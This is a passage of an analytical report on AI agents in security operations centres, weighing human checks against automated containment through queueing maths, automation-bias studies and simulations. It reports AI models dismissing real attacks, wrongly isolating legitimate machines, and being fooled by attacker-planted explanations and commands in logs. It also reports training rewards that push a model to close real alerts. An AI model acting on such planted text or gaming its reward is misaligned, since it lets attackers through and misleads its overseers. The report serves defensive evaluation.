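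Suppose the attacker with the stolen password needs 12 minutes to copy the most important files. A detection rule that waits until the account has opened 400 files might fire after 10 minutes, leaving 2 minutes to respond. Both responses in the earlier comparison would then be too late, since the one with an analyst on call took 10 minutes and the one without any human check took 3.

A rule that fires on the login from a new country would leave the full 12 minutes, and the analyst could finish her check with two minutes to spare. In this example, earlier detection gains ten minutes, while removing the check gains only seven. But the earlier rule would also fire whenever an employee travels.

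### Attacks by time left

Most of the cases above can be sorted only by the maximum time they could have left for a check, because their intervals start before detection. The interval of two hours and 40 minutes at OpenAI is an exception because it starts with an alert.

| Time left, at most | Cases | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ransomware victims who first hear from the attacker | No response comes in time, with or without a check |
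| Seconds | The fastest breakout, at 27 seconds | Yes, if reaching a second machine counts as serious harm |
| Minutes | Hugging Face's first leaked credentials (3 minutes), the fast data theft (4), the average criminal breakout (29) | Yes for the first two; for the third it depends on the SOC |
| Hours | The second group's first activity after FAKEUPDATES (just over 1 hour), the secrets at OpenAI (under 3), Hugging Face's source code (about 33) | No, if someone picks up the alert promptly |
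| Days or more | Espionage that continues for months | Usually not, since one more hour adds little to the harm |

Whether a SOC can prevent the average criminal breakout, which comes after 29 minutes, depends heavily on how it responds. Of the responses compared earlier, the fully manual one takes 56 minutes and would be far too late. The one with software gathering the evidence takes 28 minutes and would just succeed if detection were immediate. With an analyst on call as well, the response would succeed even if detection took 15 minutes.

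In the fastest attacks, removing the check may not be enough. The three-minute response without a human check would not stop a breakout at 27 seconds. To prevent the data theft that began at four minutes, the software would have to detect the intruder within the first minute.

With these invented times, removing the check from a SOC that has an analyst on call changes the outcome only when an attack leaves between three and ten minutes. Both responses fail if there is less time and succeed if there is more. The premise holds, since some attacks do leave so little time, but an average breakout time and a median hand-off time aren't enough to work out how many. To find out, a SOC could measure the time from each alert to the first serious harm in its own past incidents.

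## How long a human check takes and what it catches

The second premise is that a useful human check takes some minimum time, however good the analyst's tools are. This is hard to deny, since she has to read something before she can judge it. But the minimum may be much shorter than the five minutes in the earlier examples. Most of the delay may come from waiting and gathering evidence rather than judging, as in the earlier comparison of response times. The check also has to catch mistakes, because a person who approves everything only adds delay.

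### Waiting for an analyst

Suppose a check takes five minutes on average, so one analyst can do 12 an hour, and alerts arrive at random at an average of six an hour. She is busy only half the time, but alerts still queue because some arrive close together and some checks run long. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the mean total time from an alert's arrival to the end of its check:

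*T* = 1 / (*m* − *a*),

where *m* is the number of checks she can do in an hour and *a* is the number of alerts that arrive in an hour. At six alerts an hour, *T* is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes. At 11 it is a full hour. (The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently of one another and that the length of a check follows an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones.)

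| Alerts per hour | Share of time the analyst is busy | Mean wait (minutes) | Mean total, with the check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 67% | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 83% | 25 | 30 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 | 60 |

In every row, the analyst spends an average of five minutes on each alert. If software closed five routine alerts an hour, a SOC in the last row would move to the first, and its remaining alerts would get the same check an average of 50 minutes sooner. Automating some cases can therefore let analysts check the others sooner.

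The gain shrinks if the routine alerts were also quick to check. If the six remaining alerts take eight minutes each on average, the mean total time is 40 minutes rather than 10. The software may also close a real attack as routine, and then nobody checks it.

Changing the order of the queue also helps. Suppose that one of the 11 alerts an hour is urgent and that the analyst turns to it as soon as she finishes her current check. Urgent alerts then take 10 minutes on average, as they would in a SOC with about half as many alerts, and the others take 65 minutes instead of 60. But someone or something has to recognise the urgent alert before anyone has checked it, and the software at Hugging Face failed to do that.

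These are averages, and the alert for an attack may take longer. Even at six alerts an hour, about one in 20 takes more than half an hour if the analyst works through them in order.

### Gathering the evidence

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 months of fieldwork at a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as junior analysts. To trace an alert, an analyst looked up an outside address in threat databases, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, worked out which device had that machine's network address at the time, and found the device's owner. Each step depended on the one before. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting. Judging whether the alert showed a real intrusion took "a small fraction of the elapsed time".

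The researchers built an AI agent that does the lookups and drafts a report but leaves the decision to the analyst. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. They measured the saving against the analysts' own reports of how long the manual work took. Because use was voluntary, the heaviest users may also be the people it helped most.

Another estimate comes from Microsoft, which sells Copilot, an AI assistant for security teams. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), organisations that adopted Copilot resolved incidents about 30% faster than a control group in the third month, with no significant difference in the first two. The third-month result only just reached statistical significance. Time to resolution also includes everything from the queue to the repair, so the study can't show which part became shorter.

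### Judging emails in under a minute

A later Microsoft experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), comes closer to timing judgement alone. Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and asked each to decide which of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious were malicious. The analysts didn't have to search for evidence, because each email came with a folder of screenshots, links and attachments.

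Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. Another 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top. The remaining 59 got the same order as the second group but didn't know an agent had set it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

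The control group averaged 57 seconds per email and the group with verdicts averaged 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A human check can therefore take about a minute when the case is simple and the evidence is ready. That would fit within the four minutes before the fast data theft described earlier, but not within the 27 seconds of the fastest breakout.

But the checks were not very accurate. Analysts in the control group missed about a fifth of the malicious emails and flagged roughly a third of the harmless ones. The scoring encouraged them to flag when in doubt, which explains some of the false alarms. Even so, the one-minute minimum applies to checks at this level of accuracy, and a more reliable check may well take longer.

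Microsoft's headline results are much more favourable. Bono reports that analysts using the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and scored 77% higher on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. Both figures rest on the assumption that nobody reviews the emails the agent labels harmless, which is how the product normally works. Bono attributes 83% of the gain in speed to analysts skipping those emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

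The headline figures also come from a sample of 93 emails on which the agent made no mistakes. Bono made a more conservative estimate by assuming that the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its malicious verdicts are correct, and that 20% of all emails are malicious. Under these assumptions, the speedup fell to about threefold, and the share of attacks caught did not differ significantly from the control group's.

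Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one of each kind, to see whether analysts would notice the agent's errors. He told the group that saw verdicts how often the agent was right. The control group judged the same kinds of emails without verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | What the figures count | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analyst reached the same verdict | 88% | 82% |
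| "Not malicious", correct | Analyst reached the same verdict | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analyst made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Analyst made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

Seeing a "not malicious" verdict made a large difference. It helped analysts when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they missed nearly half of the attacks, compared with 17% in the control group. Seeing a "malicious" verdict made no statistically significant difference, and Bono concludes that analysts don't simply rubber-stamp such verdicts. They still accepted more than half of the false ones. If the agent had been proposing containment, those would have been wrongful containments that passed a human check. (The example for the act-or-check rule assumed that a check catches 80% of such mistakes; here the analysts caught 46%.)

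Bono argues that analysts should skip the emails the agent calls harmless because they mostly agree with its verdicts, but the trial's rates make the case for skipping them less clear. Under his less favorable assumptions, the agent would call 800 of 1,000 emails harmless, including 40 attacks. Analysts who reviewed all 800 with the verdicts visible would spend about 11 hours, catch about 22 of the 40 attacks, and wrongly flag about 106 harmless emails. If a single stolen password can open a file server full of customer records, stopping 22 attacks may justify 11 hours of review. Bono works for the company that sells the agent, and his recommendation matches how the product already works.

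### Which mistake practitioners fear more

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff about their views on language models between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees came from 17 organisations, mostly in Europe, and ranged from analysts and engineers to heads of security. All had used language models.

Analysts disagreed about automated response. One thought acting late was a greater risk than acting on a model's mistake, saying "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. Some heads of security said the number of alerts left them no choice but to automate. One had already automated part of the response to logins to the same account from two places too far apart to travel between in the time.

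People disagree partly because they have different actions in mind. The analyst who worried about delay was talking about a locked account. A SOC manager who worried about mistakes cited blocking a business partner's domain and isolating a critical server. Both can be right, though even a lockout may matter a lot to the employee in her hotel, who can't work until the next day.

Many interviewees used to worry most about false alarms and now worry more about missed attacks. A majority wanted models to err on the side of raising an alarm and leave the final check to people. That would be safer only if people had time to check the extra alarms. If those alarms increased the number of cases reaching the analyst in the queue example from six an hour to 11, a real attack would take an hour to get through the queue instead of 10 minutes.

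Almost all the interviewees rated over-reliance on the model the highest of the risks they discussed, and a few admitted that they didn't always verify its output. They blamed inexperience, tiredness, time pressure and habit. One manager said the model works well for a while, so people "skip the review, because it's easier", and then keep skipping it. These are opinions and recollections, so they can't show how often people skip reviews.

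### When approval becomes nominal

Approval is nominal when a person would accept a wrong proposal about as readily as a right one. The approvals in Microsoft's trial were weak but not nominal. Analysts who saw verdicts agreed with 86% of the correct "not malicious" verdicts and 46% of the wrong ones.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a check is only a formality. At the university SOC, analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. They may have checked it and found it correct, or they may not have looked closely. It is hard to tell which without knowing what happened when the output was wrong.

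The queue puts pressure on people to approve without looking. At 11 alerts an hour, an analyst who cut her average check from five minutes to four would reduce the mean total time from 60 minutes to 15. The dashboard would show the same improvement whether she saved that minute by no longer copying addresses between browser tabs or by no longer looking for an innocent explanation, but only the second would let more mistakes through.

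Automation bias is people's over-reliance on automated advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how it can lead people to overlook a problem that the system didn't flag or to act on bad advice from it. The extent of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and included deliberate errors. Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

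Having to enter corrections led workers to reject fewer figures, including wrong ones. They still got slightly more answers right than the other workers, 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' other characteristics. In a SOC, the equivalent would be a form that asks for a written reason whenever an analyst overrules the agent. The experiment suggests that such a form would discourage some good objections along with some bad ones.

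The kind of error mattered more. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Analysts might similarly notice that an agent has the wrong machine name but miss that the "data theft" is a scheduled backup. One SOC manager in the interviews had a model that kept making this mistake because it lacked information about the company's normal routine.

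People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and a bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on an answer whether they got it right or wrong. This is a problem for organisations that use review time as evidence of a careful check, although workers who spent more time on the task as a whole did somewhat better in the statistical model.

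### Whether expertise protects

Results from online workers paid a small fee to check emissions figures may not apply to professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

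The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assessments with AI, an expert who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier paper on the experiment, explains that this is a share of all assessments with AI, including those where the AI was right. The share must therefore be higher among cases where the AI was wrong.

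Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more on the AI when they were rushed. Experts who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure is mixed, and that some studies found people rely on automation less when time is short.

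A review of earlier experiments gives more reason to expect that professionals do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did a task from their own work. Other studies of such experts did find the bias, but with much weaker evidence. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the advice properly. The bonus in the experiment by Beck and colleagues did not help, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but it was less than one pound and only the top tenth could win it.

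Military training may help as well. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and then offered them advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for a public sample of similar age and education. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. An analyst who rejected correct containment proposals that often would leave many attacks running.

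Microsoft's trial is the most relevant of these tests to a SOC because it used security analysts on a familiar kind of task. Its result is less reassuring, since "not malicious" verdicts nearly tripled the share of planted attacks the analysts missed, despite their expertise. They were judging another company's emails in a paid exercise, and might be more careful when their own employer is at risk or less careful at the end of a long shift.

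A more accurate agent could make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 200 good proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

None of these experiments measured containment decisions, and published figures on how often analysts approve an AI agent's containment requests are hard to find. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, say that few studies examine how displaying a model's confidence affects analysts' decisions, and their own test uses simulated analysts. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which junior and senior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. To settle the question here, the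 experiment would also have to ask analysts to approve or refuse containment, and include some proposals that would cut off legitimate users.

### When AI prepares the evidence

A common reply to the second premise is that AI can gather the evidence and leave only the judgement to the analyst. The university SOC shows that this can work, and it could save a lot of time, since judgement took only a small part of the time there. But the analyst may not notice that a record is missing if the AI never fetched it.

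In a study that Banstola and colleagues cite, Kramer and colleagues had 18 analysts work with 50 real incidents and found that summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details. A model can also give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong verdict, so explanations don't solve the problem. Two of the SOC staff in the interviews made similar points, and one added that the sources a model cites aren't always reliable.

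Banstola and colleagues designed their agent so that analysts can check its work. It presents evidence in the same format as a manual report, and when it looks something up, a browser also opens the page and takes a screenshot. The analyst can then compare the model's text with the original result in seconds. The agent can only read data, so a bad investigation can't change any of the SOC's systems. The screenshots help analysts catch misquoted evidence, but not notice lookups that the agent skipped.

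Analysts could also rewrite the agent's instructions, including the order of its searches and when it should abandon a line of inquiry. Those who did this more became more comfortable trusting the results. Banstola and colleagues count that as a success, and it may be one, since the analysts knew their systems well. But Ziadeh and Knoche describe a "customisation bias", in which people trust an AI too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. An analyst who tells the agent to stop searching once it finds a routine software update will also be inclined to believe that the update explains the alert, so when she checks the result, she is partly checking her own assumption.

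Several measures can keep a check more independent:

- The analyst records her own verdict before she sees the model's.
- Ordinary code fetches a fixed set of records for each type of alert, so the model can add evidence but can't leave any of those records out.
- The screen lists searches that failed or returned nothing.
- Every claim in the summary links to the original record, and the analyst can search the logs herself.
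- The team plants wrong proposals, including wrong dismissals, and counts how many the analysts catch.

Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more appropriately, and decide more accurately, when they form a view before seeing its recommendation. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who never saw the model's verdicts caught many more of the planted attacks than analysts who did, but they also flagged 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14%. Showing analysts the verdict after they have formed a view might reduce those false alarms without losing the attacks, but the trial didn't test this.

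In the stolen-password case, the analyst might first see the login record, the list of opened files and the employee's travel bookings, and reach a verdict before reading the agent's. The bookings are the evidence most likely to save an innocent employee from a lockout. If the search for bookings failed, the screen has to show that, because a summary that mentions no trip looks the same whether the employee stayed at home or the booking system was down.

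## Errors when AI decides what to contain and what to dismiss

If nobody checks the agent's verdict on whether the password was stolen, a mistake either locks out an employee or closes the alert while the attacker is still copying files.

In 2026, two researchers published simulations in which AI models could decide what to contain and what to dismiss without approval. The models dismissed many real attacks in one simulation and often contained legitimate users and machines in the other.

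### A simulated company under attack

Jérémy Canale's preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) simulates a company modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. It produces about 415,000 log events a day.

The simulator adds 26 types of attack, such as an account that logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. It also adds harmless activity that looks like an attack, including nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during a breakdown. The simulator labels every event, so Canale knew which alerts were false, something a real SOC often doesn't know.

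The response test covered a day and a half, during which 73 attacks began. Detection software combined weak signals about the same person or machine into 114 alerts. Of these, 65 showed one of the attacks and 49 were false alarms. The 65 real alerts covered only 39 attacks, so neither a person nor a model reading the alerts could have stopped the other 34.

A language model read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as the user's role and usual working hours. It labeled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. Canale compared ways of responding. Under full review, a person examined every alert. Under automatic response, software immediately isolated the user or machine if the label was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the label was "benign", and sent the rest to a person.

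| | Full review | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic response was about three times as fast and needed 70 fewer reviews a day, but it stopped only about half as many attacks. It took 16 containment actions a day, two of them wrongful. In one case, it isolated an engineer who was dealing with a breakdown.

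The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so they don't show that automatic response contained the same attacks 20 minutes sooner. After 28.7 minutes, full review had contained 16 attacks (half of its 32), and automatic response had contained between 9 and 17. Full review would probably have been better if the attacks took an hour to do harm. Automatic response might have been better if they did harm within ten minutes, but Canale doesn't report how many attacks each policy had contained by then.

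The figures for full review also depend on assumptions about the reviewers. Canale drew the review delay from a "working-hours distribution" that he doesn't describe, and a SOC with analysts on call at night might respond much faster. He also doesn't give an error rate for the reviewers or explain why they contained 32 attacks rather than all 39 that had an alert. Real analysts would miss some attacks. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts working without AI missed about a fifth of malicious emails. If reviewers missed a fifth of the 32 attacks, they would still contain about 26, and they would have to miss almost half to do as badly as the automatic response.

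### How a faster response stopped fewer attacks

The software was fairly accurate when it acted, with 14 of its 16 daily actions correct. It missed attacks mainly by closing alerts. If each action answered one alert, the software closed about 54 alerts a day without human review, although only about 33 a day were false alarms.

Canale measured these losses directly by giving the same 114 alerts to two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4. Both cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to about 3. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks (31%), and flash-lite did so for 17 (44%), so analysts would never have heard of those attacks. Canale doesn't say which model he used in the response test, but the gap between the two policies was 15 attacks, which is close to the losses measured here.

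The models found harmless explanations for real attacks. Every event they cited had happened, and when Canale repeated a triage run, he got the same verdict on every alert. Checking the citations or asking the model twice would therefore have caught few of these mistakes.

With the background facts about people and machines, flash-lite passed 30% of the 73 attacks to analysts, compared with 21% without them. When it could also search for further events, it passed on 47% of the attacks, but it also passed on 18.7 false alarms a day instead of 2.7.

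A SOC can let software contain machines without letting it close alerts. The software could isolate a machine when the model is confident that an attack is real, and every other alert would go to a person. In the simulated company, this would have left about 60 reviews a day instead of 76. Analysts would have saved much less time than if the model could also close alerts, but it couldn't have dismissed a real attack without their review. Canale didn't test this arrangement.

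In a test, a stricter version of the automatic response, which acted only when the model's confidence was at least 0.95, took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Over the day and a half, that comes to 21 actions, two of them wrongful, compared with 24 actions, three of them wrongful, under the lower threshold. The stricter policy avoided one wrongful containment but missed two correct ones, which is too small a difference to favour either policy.

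A threshold like this helps only if the model is right more often when its stated confidence is higher. One test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25. The two Google models scored 0.25 and 0.18, so the first did no better than a constant 50%.

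The share of wrongful actions would probably be much higher in a real company. The simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, and more than half of its alerts were real. The software contained a user or machine in response to about 32% of the real alerts (21 of 65) and 6% of the false ones (3 of 49), again assuming one action per alert. At those rates, it would take about three correct actions and six wrongful ones in the earlier example, where only 10 of 110 alerts were real. Two thirds of its containments would then hit legitimate users or machines, even though the model would be no worse at judging alerts.

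Models dismissed a far smaller share of real attacks in another test than in the simulated company. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models 135 network alerts, of which 55 were real attacks. GPT-5 recognised all 80 false alarms but dismissed three real attacks (about 5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed only one real attack (about 2%) but mistook seven false alarms for attacks.

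Jajodia and colleagues may have set their models an easier task than Canale did. Their models could open the recorded network traffic and run analysis tools on it, while Canale's saw at most 25 events per alert in the main test. Many of the false alarms in the Jajodia test came from ordinary traffic, such as video and audio, rather than from activity designed to resemble an attack. The choice of model also mattered. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini dismissed eight of the 55 attacks and mistook 34 of the 80 false alarms for attacks.

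### Fixed limits on what the model may close

Canale later built a system in which fixed rules decided which alerts the model could close. Better detection software first combined signals from linked accounts, machines and services. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, as did every alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model judged the rest and could close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9.

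Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the AI model's verdict, and the other 25 reached them only if the model didn't dismiss them. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Losing none of 25 attacks is limited evidence, because a model that lost 11% of such attacks in the long run would still lose none of 25 about one time in twenty. After settling the design, Canale generated three new periods, in which Gemini 4 lost four of the 128 attacks that the software had detected. That is 3%, compared with 31% when the same model could close any alert.

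The better detection software made the biggest difference. In one of the simulated periods, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks in front of analysts with the simpler software and 67% with the better one, with the same number of false alarms. The better software raised alerts on several accounts and machines for each attack. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Requiring high confidence kept four more attacks in front of analysts but added 2.5 false alarms a day.

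The limits also reduced how much work the model could take over. Analysts still received about 124 alerts a day, compared with 162 without the model. Limits on closing alerts also can't help with an attack that never triggers an alert. The system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 17% of other attacks.

The confidence requirement failed completely with another model. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, and every training answer had a confidence of 0.9. The model then gave 0.9 for all its own answers, so the requirement never stopped it from closing an alert. It missed 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. A version trained for longer missed none, but only because it closed fewer alerts.

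Training can also reward a model for dismissing attacks. Canale gave the small model further training with points for its verdicts. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was false and lost 1 point if it was real. Sending it to a person earned nothing if it was false and half a point if it was real. If an alert has a chance *p* of being real, the average points are:

- for closing it: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
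- for sending it to a person: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert therefore earns more points whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model that maximised its points would close one with a 39% chance of being an attack.

The results fit this incentive, though not perfectly. Before the further training, the model wrongly closed 36% of real alerts for types of attack missing from its training. In six runs of the further training, that figure rose to between 43% and 86%. But in a separate run where the training covered every type of attack in the test, wrongful closures fell from 27% to 16%. Canale treats the incentive as a hypothesis, since making the penalty for closing a real alert five times as large had mixed results.

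### Agents that contain too much

The models in the second simulation had the opposite problem. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave an AI agent an incident much like the stolen-password one. A second model plays the attacker, who sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to take it. The attacker follows these steps in a fixed order and continues unless the defending agent contains the attack.

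Each episode lasts up to 15 steps. The agent can search logs, open emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and submit a report. Some of the evidence contains text planted to mislead the agent. Barnes scored the agent's actions rather than its written conclusions, and reports on 40 episodes for each of four models.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
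|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average step of first containment | 4.1 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| Episodes with any containment | 100% | 75% | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Episodes with a wrongful containment | 82.5% | 57.5% | 65% | 45% |
| Wrongful share of episodes with any containment | 83% | 77% | 70% | 72% |
| Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | 37.5% | 43% | 54% | 39% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often contained something legitimate as well. They took a little over four wrongful actions for every ten correct ones.

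GPT-5.2 acted earliest and made a wrongful containment in the most episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 acted latest and did so in the fewest. Much of this difference comes from how often the models acted at all, so it is weaker evidence that haste causes mistakes than it first appears. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes and therefore could not have contained the wrong machine in those. The fourth row of the table, calculated from the two rows above it, leaves out episodes like these. In the remaining episodes, the four models made a wrongful containment 70% to 83% of the time, a much smaller spread.

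Every episode contained a real attack, so by doing nothing in those 15 episodes, Sonnet 4.5 left an attacker free to continue. Barnes deliberately set no penalty for missed containment because he wanted to measure whether agents choose the right actions before measuring whether they act enough.

Even without this problem, a comparison of four models couldn't show that acting early causes errors. Their developers trained them differently, and a model that uses its tools readily will act both early and often. An early first action also leaves more steps in which to make a mistake. The pattern could also be due to chance. If the four error rates in the third row were assigned to the models at random, they would line up with speed at least this well one time in six. A better experiment would use a single model and randomly vary the earliest step at which it could contain anything.

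The last row is more informative about speed and checking. Sonnet 4.5 waited more than twice as long as GPT-5.2 before acting, but it looked at trusted evidence about the target only slightly more often, before 39% of its actions compared with 37.5% for GPT-5.2. The wait was measured in steps, each of which is one action by the agent, so the results don't show how many minutes a better check would have taken.

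The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear. Barnes describes a test set with 20 scenarios at the difficulty level he used, but reports running 40 at that level. If he ran each of 20 scenarios twice, the 40 results are less independent than they appear. Even with 40 separate scenarios, a rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Developers have since replaced all four models, and published repeats of the test are hard to find.

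Differences in the instructions may partly explain why the models in the two simulations erred in opposite directions. Canale told his models that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and gave examples. Barnes listed every containment tool and showed the agent how to use each one. Barnes also noticed that models contained less when the evidence looked less realistic. Neither researcher varied the instructions to measure their effect, and they mostly used different models. Even so, a SOC shouldn't assume a model that overreacted in one test will do the same on the SOC's own systems.

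### How attackers can use an unchecked response

An attacker can try to cause either kind of error by putting misleading text where the agent will read it, such as in the subject of an email, the name of a program or the reason given for a request.

An attacker can try to get an attack dismissed by writing something that makes it look authorised. Canale first tried planting direct orders to the model, such as a demand to classify the activity as harmless. These almost never worked. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none.

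Plausible explanations worked better. Canale had another model play an attacker who invented routine reasons for the activity and tried again after seeing the verdict. Flash-lite dismissed 19 of 46 suitable attacks without any manipulation. The attacker got it to dismiss 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to fool. It dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without manipulation and 17% of the rest after one attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that share.

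Telling the model to ignore orders in the logs doesn't help much against a false explanation, because an explanation isn't an order and the model still has to decide whether it is true. An analyst may believe the same explanation, but she can phone the engineer whose maintenance work it mentions, while the model in this test could only read what it was given.

Real attackers would usually find this harder. The simulated attacker saw the model's verdict after every attempt, and most attempts led the model to call the activity malicious. A real attacker who failed like this might lose access before he could try again. The fixed limits also helped. With them in place, the simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. It persuaded Gemini 4 to close an alert in two of them, but each attack had another alert that it couldn't influence.

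An attacker can also provoke wrongful containment by planting false evidence. If the evidence links a payment server to an attack, an agent may isolate the server and cause an outage itself. The attacker needs only a way to put the server's name into something the agent reads, not access to the server. Simple rules have the same weakness. If software locks an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out.

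To measure how often planted text misled the agents, Barnes counted the episodes in which they used a name, such as a machine or domain name, that appeared only in that text.

| Planted text | Episodes in which the agent used it |
|---|---|
| Crude commands | 0–7% |
| Text that fits the situation | 15–25% |
| Complex or multilingual text | 0–10% |

The ranges cover the four models. Barnes counted any use of a tool, which could include a harmless search, so the ranges don't show how often the planted text caused a wrongful containment. As in the simulated company, believable text was more effective than commands.

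Fast automated response helps an attacker who wants to trigger containment, because the software does the damage before anyone can question the evidence. Speed helps much less when the attacker wants an alert dismissed. That attacker benefits because nobody checks the decision, and would benefit just as much if the software took an hour to close the alert.

### Why dismissed attacks stay hidden

Employees complain when the software wrongly locks them out, but an attacker whose alert was wrongly dismissed has reason to keep quiet. A team's own records will therefore overstate how often its software makes wrongful containments and understate how often it makes wrongful dismissals.

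This can lead a team to make its software worse. Suppose the team hears about 90% of wrongful containments but only 10% of wrongful dismissals. After complaints from locked-out employees, it tells the software to act less often and close more alerts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Errors in a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful containments | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongful dismissals | 10 | 20 |
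| All errors | 20 | 25 |
| Errors the team hears about | 10 | 6.5 |

The team would see its errors fall by a third, although they had actually risen by a quarter. Most of the new errors would be missed attacks, which may do far more harm than locking someone out of email for a morning. If the team then trained the next model on its closed alerts as examples of harmless activity, that model would learn to dismiss the same attacks.

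Some errors don't follow this pattern. Nobody works directly on a backup server, so if software wrongly isolates one, the team may not notice until it needs the backups. Victims do notice ransomware, although usually after the damage is done. Spies are the clearest example of attackers who go unnoticed. In Mandiant's investigations, they typically stayed hidden for months, long enough for a wrongly closed alert to disappear from the logs.

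Adding another agent to look for missed attacks may not help much. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on disk copies from ten compromised cloud machines, along with each machine's alerts and scan results. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. None found and planned repairs for everything on even one machine. If the first agent has closed an alert and removed it from view, the second would have to find the attack without it.

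Analysts can look for wrongly dismissed attacks by reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, but this takes a lot of work when real attacks are rare. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a real attack, a sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, analysts would have to review about 3,000 closed alerts. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours.

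## Outages caused by fast security actions in live systems

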